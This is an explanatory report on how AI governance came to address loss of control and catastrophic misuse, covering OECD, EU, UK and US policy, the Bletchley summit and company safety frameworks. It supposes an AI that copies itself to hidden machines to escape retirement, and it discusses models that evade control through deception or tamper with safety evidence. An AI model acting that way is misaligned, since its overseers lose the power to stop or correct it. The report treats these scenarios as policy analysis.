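# How loss of control and catastrophic misuse of AI became covered risks after 2023

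## The two risks, what counts as coverage, and the position before 2023

AI governance is the body of laws, official strategies, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Until about 2023, most of it dealt with harms that existing systems were causing or soon would, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, careless handling of personal data, and unsafe products. Researchers had long discussed two other risks that legislators had only recently taken up. People might lose control of a very capable AI system, and someone might use one to kill or injure people on a large scale. By the end of 2026, leading AI companies had published policies on both risks, several governments had set up institutes to test for them, and the European Union and some US states had adopted binding rules about them. The two risks started from different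 positions, which affects how large a change this was for each.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, and that they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company might give an AI system full access to its servers and the task of keeping a service online. By the time the engineers decide to retire the system, it has copied itself to rented machines under accounts they don't know about, and it keeps running after they switch off the original. If the engineers could find and delete the copies in an afternoon, the system would have malfunctioned, but they would still have control of it.

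Catastrophic misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm. For instance, a few people with some laboratory training might make and release a dangerous virus after a model guides them through the steps where earlier amateurs failed. The model does what its users ask, so the danger comes from their intent and from how easily the developer's product helps them carry it out.

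Loss of control and catastrophic misuse are not the only ways AI can do harm, or the most common. Following earlier work, Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, sorted the dangers into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Loss of control would count as an accident, since nobody intends it, but most AI accidents are different. When driving software misreads a stop sign and hits another car, the maker can withdraw the software, and it does not resist. A hiring program that marks women down may wrong a great many applicants, but it falls under neither risk, because its owner can switch it off and nobody set out to cause mass harm. Structural risks are harder to blame on anyone. If a whole industry adopts AI at once and wages fall, every system may be working as designed and every user may be acting within the law.

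The boundaries of these categories are unclear. Someone could deliberately release a self-copying system as a weapon, which would be misuse at the outset and loss of control from then on. "Mass harm" also has no agreed threshold. An attack that cuts off a country's electricity in winter presumably meets it, while a fraud that empties a thousand bank accounts presumably does not. These borderline cases hardly arise in official documents from before 2023, because few of those documents describe either risk in enough detail.

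### Five levels of coverage

A leader can mention a risk in a speech without giving anyone the job of dealing with it. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". This was loss of control as films portray it, and the speech gave nobody any new responsibility for the risk. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) note in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that no policy immediately followed.

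Coverage is the extent to which laws, policies and institutions deal with a risk. The scale below divides it into five levels. The scale has no official standing, but this report uses it to compare very different kinds of documents. The right-hand column applies it to a risk unrelated to AI.

| Level | What it takes | Defective car brakes in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A law, strategy or policy mentions the risk | Road traffic rules list brakes among the parts that must work |
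| Assigned | A particular body has the job of dealing with it | A government agency supervises vehicle testing |
| Tested for | Somebody checks for it by a set method | Garages measure the brakes every year once a car is three years old |
| Subject to a duty | Somebody must act on it by law | Drivers must keep their brakes in working order |
| Enforced | An authority penalizes or stops those who fail | Police and courts fine drivers who do not |

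Brakes reach the top level. Most risks that reach it pass through the lower levels first, but they don't have to. Legislators can impose a duty before anyone has a test that would show whether a company is meeting it, and a public body can run tests without the power to require anything. A risk's level also varies from country to country. The lower levels are easy to reach. One sentence in a strategy is enough for the first, and one sentence naming an office may be enough for the second. In this report, a neglected risk is one that experts take seriously but that gets no further than being named.

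### What governments had on paper

Five official texts, published between May 2019 and March 2023, show the starting point reasonably well. The last two came out after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced this kind of AI to a mass public. But both grew out of earlier work and reflect it.

The earliest is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles. Ministers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. An expert group of more than fifty people from government, industry, trade unions and research had met four times to prepare it. The five principles concern inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability.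 Under the safety principle, AI systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", both in normal use and under "foreseeable use or misuse". The Recommendation treats misuse as a condition that a product should withstand, which is a different problem from a skilled user deliberately using the product to kill people.

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence covers human control under fairness. It says that those who build or run AI should have safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", to protect rights and democratic values. This would help someone whose bank lets a computer make the final decision on a loan, but it does not cover operators who try to stop a system and fail. The definition of a system's life cycle says that the decision to retire it can come at any point while it is running, but does not address whether operators would be able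 to carry out that decision.

In May 2024, the OECD added two clauses on these risks to its AI Principles. Under the first, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or shows undesired behavior. Under the second, safeguards should address "intentional misuse". Readers who look only at the current text could mistakenly date both clauses to 2019 and conclude that governments addressed these risks in the Principles five years earlier than they did.

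The OECD's definition of an AI system also changed. The 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the European Commission adopted in 2021. Since November 2023 the definition has allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit". The old wording could still cover loss of control, since a system can do enormous damage while pursuing exactly the objective a person gave it. But the change suggests that the first drafters had not worried much about where a system's objectives come from.

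The second text would be enforceable once it became law. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the first draft of the AI Act. It divided uses of AI into those with unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. Makers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and pass an assessment before putting the system on the market. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", a concept the Commission took from product safety law. A system was high-risk if its maker meant it to be a safety component in a product such as a medical device or a toy, or if its use was listed in an annex.

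That procedure places no heavy duties on a large language model itself, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and can write, translate, program and answer questions. The model has no particular intended purpose, is not a safety component, and has uses too general to be listed in an annex. Heavy duties apply to software that uses the model to screen job applicants, but none apply when somebody asks the same model how to grow a pathogen. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) listed the reliance on intended purpose among the draft's shortcomings. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) made the same complaint to a wider public, saying that the original proposal did not deal with general-purpose systems and that its only provision for chatbots was a minimum of transparency.

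The Commission's proposal allowed it to add uses to the annex, but only within areas that the law would fix in advance. It also described the entries as uses whose risks had "already materialised" or were likely to do so in the near future. These limits were reasonable, since the Commission wanted to impose no more burden than necessary, and trying to regulate every imaginable danger produces bad law. But they meant that a more distant danger, belonging to no particular area of use, could hardly be added to the annex.

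EU lawmakers were debating general-purpose AI as a gap in a product law before ChatGPT was released, and well before the final AI Act attached duties about catastrophic risk to it. By the end of 2021 the Council of the EU (2021), where the governments of the member states negotiate, had added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI to its compromise draft. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing from a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, reports that many governments commented on the article, the French presidency considered moving it to another part of the law, and committees of the European Parliament proposed their own versions. The institute argued that AI can progress very fast and that the Act should be ready for it.

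British ministers had meanwhile gone further than either body, at least in words. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". This is the risk of losing control of a hypothetical system that could match people at nearly any intellectual task but pursued goals its makers did not intend. The next paragraph covered both misuse and loss of control, promising to protect the country from "bad actors using AI" and from "unsafe future versions of the technology itself". Two of the ten actions at the end of the governance chapter followed this up. The Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across government. Officials were also to work with defence, the security services and leading researchers to learn how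 to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

This went further than naming the risk, because an office had a task, though how much further is a matter of judgment. The office was to coordinate processes for assessing the risk, and the government's examples were reviews of officials' technical expertise and of the value of research infrastructure. The task did not require anyone to examine an AI system. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the strategy's regulatory focus stayed on bias, transparency and disruption to jobs, and that it mentioned the graver dangers as future work in a section near the end. In July 2022 the government published a policy paper asking regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", and to regulate the use of AI instead of the technology. The two papers gave civil servants little reason to think that artificial general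 intelligence was their own department's responsibility.

The most direct language came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for US industry. Congress had told it in 2020 to produce guidance on AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) appeared in January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. The framework is voluntary, and NIST had no power to enforce it. NIST advised that where "catastrophic risks are present", an organization should safely stop developing and using the system until it can manage the risks. NIST also listed, among practical approaches to safety, the ability to shut down or modify systems that don't behave as intended or expected.

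Those two passages don't amount to a policy on loss of control, because NIST declined to set a level of acceptable risk and left that to each organization. The company building a system would therefore also judge whether a catastrophic risk was present. It would have little basis for that judgment, since NIST conceded that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk. Some of the advice could even lead a company to give a dangerous system less attention. NIST said that a system that interacts only with other computers, and that has learned from non-sensitive data, "may call for lower initial prioritization". The runaway system on the company servers, in the example above, could fit that description. NIST did add that such systems can have downstream safety implications, and it recommended regular reassessment. It put misuse under security, near data poisoning and the theft of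 models, where the attacker targets the AI system itself.

In March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper it had promised in its strategy. It set out general principles, including fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, at first without any legal duty to do so. Ministers acknowledged that some AI risks might not clearly fall to any existing regulator, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Britain keeps its roads safe largely by licensing human drivers, and when software does the driving there is nobody to license. A dedicated government centre was working on that gap. Loss of control was a wider gap of the same type. The data protection regulator might encounter one part of it and the medicines regulator another, but nobody had it as their main job.

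The government promised central functions to scan for new risks and to look for gaps between regulators' remits. It also agreed with a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, its chief scientific adviser, that rushing into regulation could stifle innovation. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), addressed to the technology ministry, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, welcomed the recognition that foundation models, the large general models that other products run on, might need their own rules. It also observed that concern about "societal-scale risks" had grown since the white paper came out in March.

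These five are a small sample of a large literature. Belfield estimated in 2020 that over a dozen sets of AI principles had appeared since 2017, and that AI researchers and campaigners had contributed to more than thirty national and international strategies. Still, the headings that official drafters chose give some idea of their concerns. NIST named seven qualities that trustworthy AI should have, which can be summarised as reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. None of these, and none of the OECD's five principles, is specifically about keeping control of a system or keeping it from people who want to build weapons. "Safe" and "secure" are broad enough to include both risks, but this is a weak form of coverage, and it may well have helped drafters to feel that they had dealt with the matter.

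### Neglected by whom?

Researchers had already paid attention to both risks. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, with a research agenda attached. Belfield counts more than 8,000 signatories. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, led to a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers endorsed. New institutions also formed in these years, including OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which began in 2016.

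These figures need some discounting. Belfield worked at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, and he was describing a movement he belonged to. Almost anyone could endorse the phrase "safe and beneficial", and several groups on his list of new institutions, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, had formed to address bias rather than catastrophe. Even so, a real field existed. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of research on how to govern very capable AI, covers threat models for extreme risks, the prospects for making such systems pursue the goals people intend, and the actors who might regulate them. By then the field had its own research agendas and syllabi. According to the review, however, researchers had produced more organized work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals, so an official who became convinced of the danger in 2021 would have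 found little to put into a bill.

Legislators had heard the warnings and deliberately set them aside. In 2018, after a long inquiry into AI, a House of Lords select committee concluded that the real risks and opportunities were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines. Ritchie and colleagues describe the same division across British policy in those years, with the safety movement focused on severe harms from future systems and legislators on unfair results from present ones. Even if the Lords were mistaken, they need not have been careless, since the systems of 2018 could not have escaped human control and some were already treating people unfairly.

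By contrast, states had worked for decades to prevent misuse of dangerous weapons and technology, independently of any concern about AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, although it has no inspectors of its own. Many countries control who may hold dangerous pathogens. Breaking into computers is a crime nearly everywhere, and national agencies defend power grids and hospitals against it. Export controls restrict the sale of technology with military uses. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, discussed using these controls to keep such technology from China and other adversaries. In their strategy of the same year, British ministers cited their powers under the National Security and Investment Act as a way to deal with "a small number of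 potentially concerning actors".

There is a decent argument that the older regimes already covered AI misuse. A ban on biological weapons applies however the culprit learned the method, and on this view the agencies that watch for dangerous people will also catch those who use AI. But much of this machinery works by controlling things and places, such as pathogen samples, laboratory licenses, shipments and networks, while a capable model might supply know-how, which those controls do not cover. The older regimes also put no obligation on the developer, the one party able to check beforehand what knowledge a model can provide and to withhold it. Neither did any of the five texts, four of which were not binding and the fifth of which was a bill still under negotiation. How much this gap matters depends on how much a model adds to what a determined person could already learn from textbooks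 and search engines. Answering that takes experiments, which none of the five texts required.

Loss of control had no comparable treaties or institutions. The closest equivalent was the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. In late 2013 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to take up the subject, and, as Belfield recounts, some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers later signed an open letter about it. The talks had produced no ban by 2020. They also addressed a different problem, whether commanders should hand the decision to kill to a machine, which can arise even when a weapon obeys its commander perfectly. Outside those talks, a government worried about a system that its makers could not stop had no treaty to invoke and no inspectorate to call. Security agencies know, at least in outline, how to deal with a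 hostile group, but in this case they would face only a company that had made a mistake it could not undo.

At the start of 2023, loss of control had reached only the lowest level of coverage, "named", and only in some places. The UK had named it explicitly and has a weak claim to the second level because of the task it gave the Office for AI. In the United States, NIST had come close to naming it in voluntary guidance. The EU's draft required human oversight of high-risk systems but did not cover the general-purpose models that later caused most of the concern. By the definition above, loss of control was a neglected risk nearly everywhere and a borderline case in Britain.

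Catastrophic misuse needs two grades. As a matter of weapons and crime, it had reached the top of the scale in many countries, which had agencies, inspections, legal duties and prison sentences to deal with it. As a risk that arises from AI models and that their developers might have to address, it had about the same coverage as loss of control. Britain had named it, and the case for saying Britain had also assigned it was just as weak. Other countries had hardly even named it.

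## How the two risks reached government agendas in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became British prime minister. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing app in history, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Less than a year after the launch, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration that named both misuse and loss of control as dangers of advanced AI. In the months between, the British government changed its position most visibly, while the US government took stronger legal action.

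### A white paper and an open letter

In mid-March 2023, while British officials were finishing a white paper on AI regulation, OpenAI released GPT-4, a model considerably more capable than its predecessors. In the white paper, published on 29 March, the UK government promised to watch large language models closely but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them.

The white paper mentions the two risks together in one sentence, inside a box about a planned central team for monitoring risk. It gives existential risks from artificial general intelligence and "AI biosecurity risks" as examples of the "high impact but low probability" risks the team might follow. It adds that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Elsewhere it raises the possibility of requiring companies to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, an idea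 the US government took up seven months later.

On the day the white paper came out, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

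The letter contains four questions: whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, whether they should automate away all jobs, whether they should develop minds that might replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. The last two broadly concern loss of control. The first two concern misinformation and mass automation, which the British government left out of the focus of its summit that autumn. None of the four is about using AI to build a weapon. The best-known warning of the spring therefore covered different risks from those governments later settled on.

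The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no leading company announced a pause. Critics of the white paper could still cite the letter. The Conservative MP Damian Collins did so in a Commons debate on data protection, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that found the real risks of AI "mundane" in 2018, dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation". He complained mainly that it left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed.

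### From a growth fund to a safety team

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter, made a longer case in the Financial Times in April. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that God-like AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could destroy the human race. He wanted companies to cooperate instead of racing and to spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He was also open to government oversight.

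Later that month Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about growth. The money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots expected within six months, and ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption of AI could triple national productivity growth. They also wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, but largely because people and businesses would not adopt systems they did not trust.

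On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies then closest to the frontier. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The phrase was vague and came last in the list, and the statement also praised the white paper. But the prime minister had now used it in a joint statement, eight weeks after his officials had used a similar phrase only as an example of an improbable risk. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three executives also told him Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

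Six days later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, counted 350 signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had just left Google to speak freely about the risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

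The statement did not call for any work to stop, which presumably made it easier for company heads to sign than the March letter. It also did not mention jobs or propaganda, or specify how AI might cause extinction, so people worried about engineered pandemics and people worried about losing control of AI could both sign it.

In June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. He also appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June, listed safety research before the summit as a key focus of the taskforce. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models.

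His first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) shows how little expertise the government had. When he arrived in June, the technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants, and one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of such experience combined. The taskforce took its new name when the report came out on 7 September. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher.

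Hogarth justified the change of name with two examples. An AI that programs as well as people do could worsen cyberattacks, and one that models biology well could worsen biological threats. Both examples mainly concern misuse. Loss of control entered the team's work through a partner, ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. By then, the £100 million that Sunak had announced in April for public service pilots and national capability was funding a team whose stated mission was to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI.

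### Promises and an order in Washington

On 21 July President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, names biosecurity and cybersecurity as two of the most significant sources of risk. It also commits the companies to research on bias, discrimination and privacy.

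WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's briefing, quotes the commitment on testing, which lists misuse, societal risks and national security together. The fact sheet does not mention loss of control, but the full text of the commitments includes a related risk, a model's capacity to copy itself, among the things to test for. The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them.

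The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden issued on 30 October, opens with a long list of possible harms, including fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. It later defines a class of powerful models in terms that cover both catastrophic misuse and loss of control: these models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

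The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any existing model had used, and to report the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank called the order sprawling and said biosecurity was one of the few issues it addressed specifically.

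This took both risks to the fourth level of coverage in the United States, "subject to a duty", although the duty was only to report. A company that got alarming test results had to tell the government but could still release the model. The duty also rested on a presidential order, which the next president revoked in January 2025. He also told officials to review everything they had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

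### How British officials chose two risks

The order covered nearly every worry about AI raised that year. The British government wanted a narrower agenda and explained its choice in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guidance paper last updated the day before the meeting. *AI Safety Summit* first notes that AI safety has no universally agreed definition, and says it is best understood broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. This definition would include the harm done by a hiring program that marks women down.

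Officials then limited the summit to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, plus a few specialized systems with dangerous capabilities. They next picked misuse and loss of control from the harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier".

The paper gives concrete examples of misuse, such as AI helping a "bad actor" with a biological or cyber attack. It covers loss of control in one clause, about risks from advanced systems that people would want to act in line with human values and intentions, without describing what might go wrong or giving an example. The five-term glossary at the end includes mass automation, which officials had left out of the summit's focus, but neither of the two risks they had chosen. Officials seem to have been much surer of what a misuse disaster would look like than of what losing control would.

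Officials wrote that in choosing this focus they did not mean to minimize misinformation, bias and discrimination, or the potential for mass automation, which they described as risks that AI can pose "both at the frontier and not". By their own account, frontier models could cause these harms too, so the limit to frontier AI cannot fully explain why the summit would not focus on them. The other part of the explanation was that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative", and other efforts already addressed these risks. Abroad, these were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of rich democracies. At home, there was the white paper.

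This choice gave misuse and loss of control their first dedicated intergovernmental meeting as AI risks, with about 100 participants and a government research team preparing for it. It changed nothing for the other risks, which were left to "existing processes." That was a fair description for bias. The white paper pointed out that discriminatory results from an AI system may already break the Equality Act, and the EU's draft law covered hiring software. The white paper also included disinformation among its hypothetical examples of harm. For mass automation, "existing processes" overstated what was in place. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, acknowledged in her foreword to the white paper that some people feared AI would replace them, and responded by describing a future in which AI took over monotonous work.

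### What the Bletchley Declaration committed countries to

The delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. China attended and endorsed the text, along with the United States, the EU and 26 other countries.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognized substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also included much of what the British paper had set aside. One paragraph calls fairness, bias, privacy and other issues "critically important", and the passage on frontier AI mentions disinformation.

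The countries made modest promises to keep cooperating, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in light of those risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They affirmed that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged these companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

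The Declaration puts no binding duty on any company or state. It sets no capability level at which development should stop, no budget, and no deadline apart from the next meeting, and it creates no body to check whether anyone keeps the promises. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in it. It also recommends that countries consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which is close to the language of the British white paper. On the scale of coverage, the Declaration brought both risks only to the first level, but it did so in many countries at once.

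A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral, recognized the importance of working together on testing.

In the discussions, delegates were less worried about loss of control than the signatories of the spring's open letters. Frank writes that the delegates considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. But they resolved to define which decisions people should not hand to an AI system.

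### One government in March and in November

The British government's white paper gave artificial general intelligence and AI-enabled biological attacks as examples of unlikely dangers that a future team might monitor. Seven months later, the government had put such dangers at the center of an international summit and hired researchers to test for them. On 26 October, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

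The UK government's position on legislation hardly changed. In a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit, Sunak said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used in September. Testing allowed him to hold both positions, since a government can examine a model without first passing a law. But the testers' access depended on the companies' promises, so the companies still decided who could examine their models.

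### Objections to the summit's scope

Critics argued that speculative dangers were displacing harms that people already suffered. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made this case more diplomatically in a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the AI Safety Summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" Two days earlier, her administration had issued an executive order covering both bias and national security.

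Frank reports harsher criticism from civil society, where many people thought powerful companies had co-opted the idea of AI safety, and groups working on civil rights and labor feared policymakers were abandoning their causes. The summit's guest list added to the discontent because it left out most of the civil society organizations that came to London for the event. They met at the British Library instead.

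The organizers replied that the summit complemented other forums, to which Britain was referring bias and job losses. They were right that it added something, since nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, took no part in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, and none of those forums could have held the same conversation. But Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia were among the nine, which weakens the case for referring bias and job losses to forums where they had no seat. The organizers also did not keep strictly to their own scope, since delegates discussed discrimination, displaced workers and disinformation. Researchers later ran experiments to test the critics' deeper claim that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from present harms.

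Peter Kyle, who spoke on technology for the opposition Labour Party, made the opposite criticism, that the government was doing too little. He accepted that the risks were grave and said Britain therefore needed binding requirements for the companies developing powerful AI. He called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about dangers that "could end our way of life" and then declined to rush into acting on them. In February 2024 the government conceded part of this, saying it expected every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but it maintained that Britain's existing regulators were enough for now.

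## Company safety frameworks

While UK ministers put off legislation, the leading AI companies were writing their own rules. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy stating which model capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit. A company with a framework makes these decisions in advance, when no product launch depends on them, and in public, so outsiders can object if it later changes them.

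### How a framework works

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published days before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes a procedure called "responsible capability scaling". A company works out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models against the thresholds and commits to particular safeguards for any model that reaches one. If the safeguards are not in place, the company should be ready to pause development or deployment.

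Thresholds describe what a model can do, which a company can in principle find out before anyone gets hurt. But tests can miss some of a model's abilities. Models often do better when testers let them reason step by step or keep the best of several attempts, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked these basic techniques.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads met Rishi Sunak in May 2023, all have frameworks that cover biological weapons and automated AI research. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

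| Company | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | Models could replace the company's whole research staff, or the pace of AI progress doubles |
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | "High": the model is worth as much as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
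| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past, or a model could do the work of any AI research team at Google |

OpenAI has a second, higher level for each risk, called Critical. A company would reach this level for AI research if models improved by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and continued at that pace for several months.

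### Biological weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns existing weapons and people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic supposes there might be a few hundred such specialists.

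To test for the lower threshold, Anthropic has asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it, according to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Participants only wrote plans, so the trial could not show whether anyone could have grown and released a pathogen. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later.

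Anthropic calls these safeguards its ASL-3 protections, after its scale of AI Safety Levels. Separate programs called classifiers scan users' requests and the model's answers to block help with weapons. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around the restrictions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without classifiers.

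Anthropic also wanted to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Its staff built an automated system for attacking the classifiers and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September. This work is useful and more specific than anything governments asked for in 2023, but Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

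The final step is to withhold a model, or stop developing it, if it lacks adequate safeguards. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In 2025 Anthropic had a similar rule against training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. It did not have to withhold Claude Opus 4 under that rule because it had the ASL-3 protections ready at launch.

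### Automated AI research

Automated AI research could lead to loss of control by speeding up progress until dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can build safeguards against them. Once AI systems do much of the work behind a company's safety assessments, a system with unintended goals could also corrupt the safeguards by tampering with the evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, assessments at this stage should consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

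Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI gave such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

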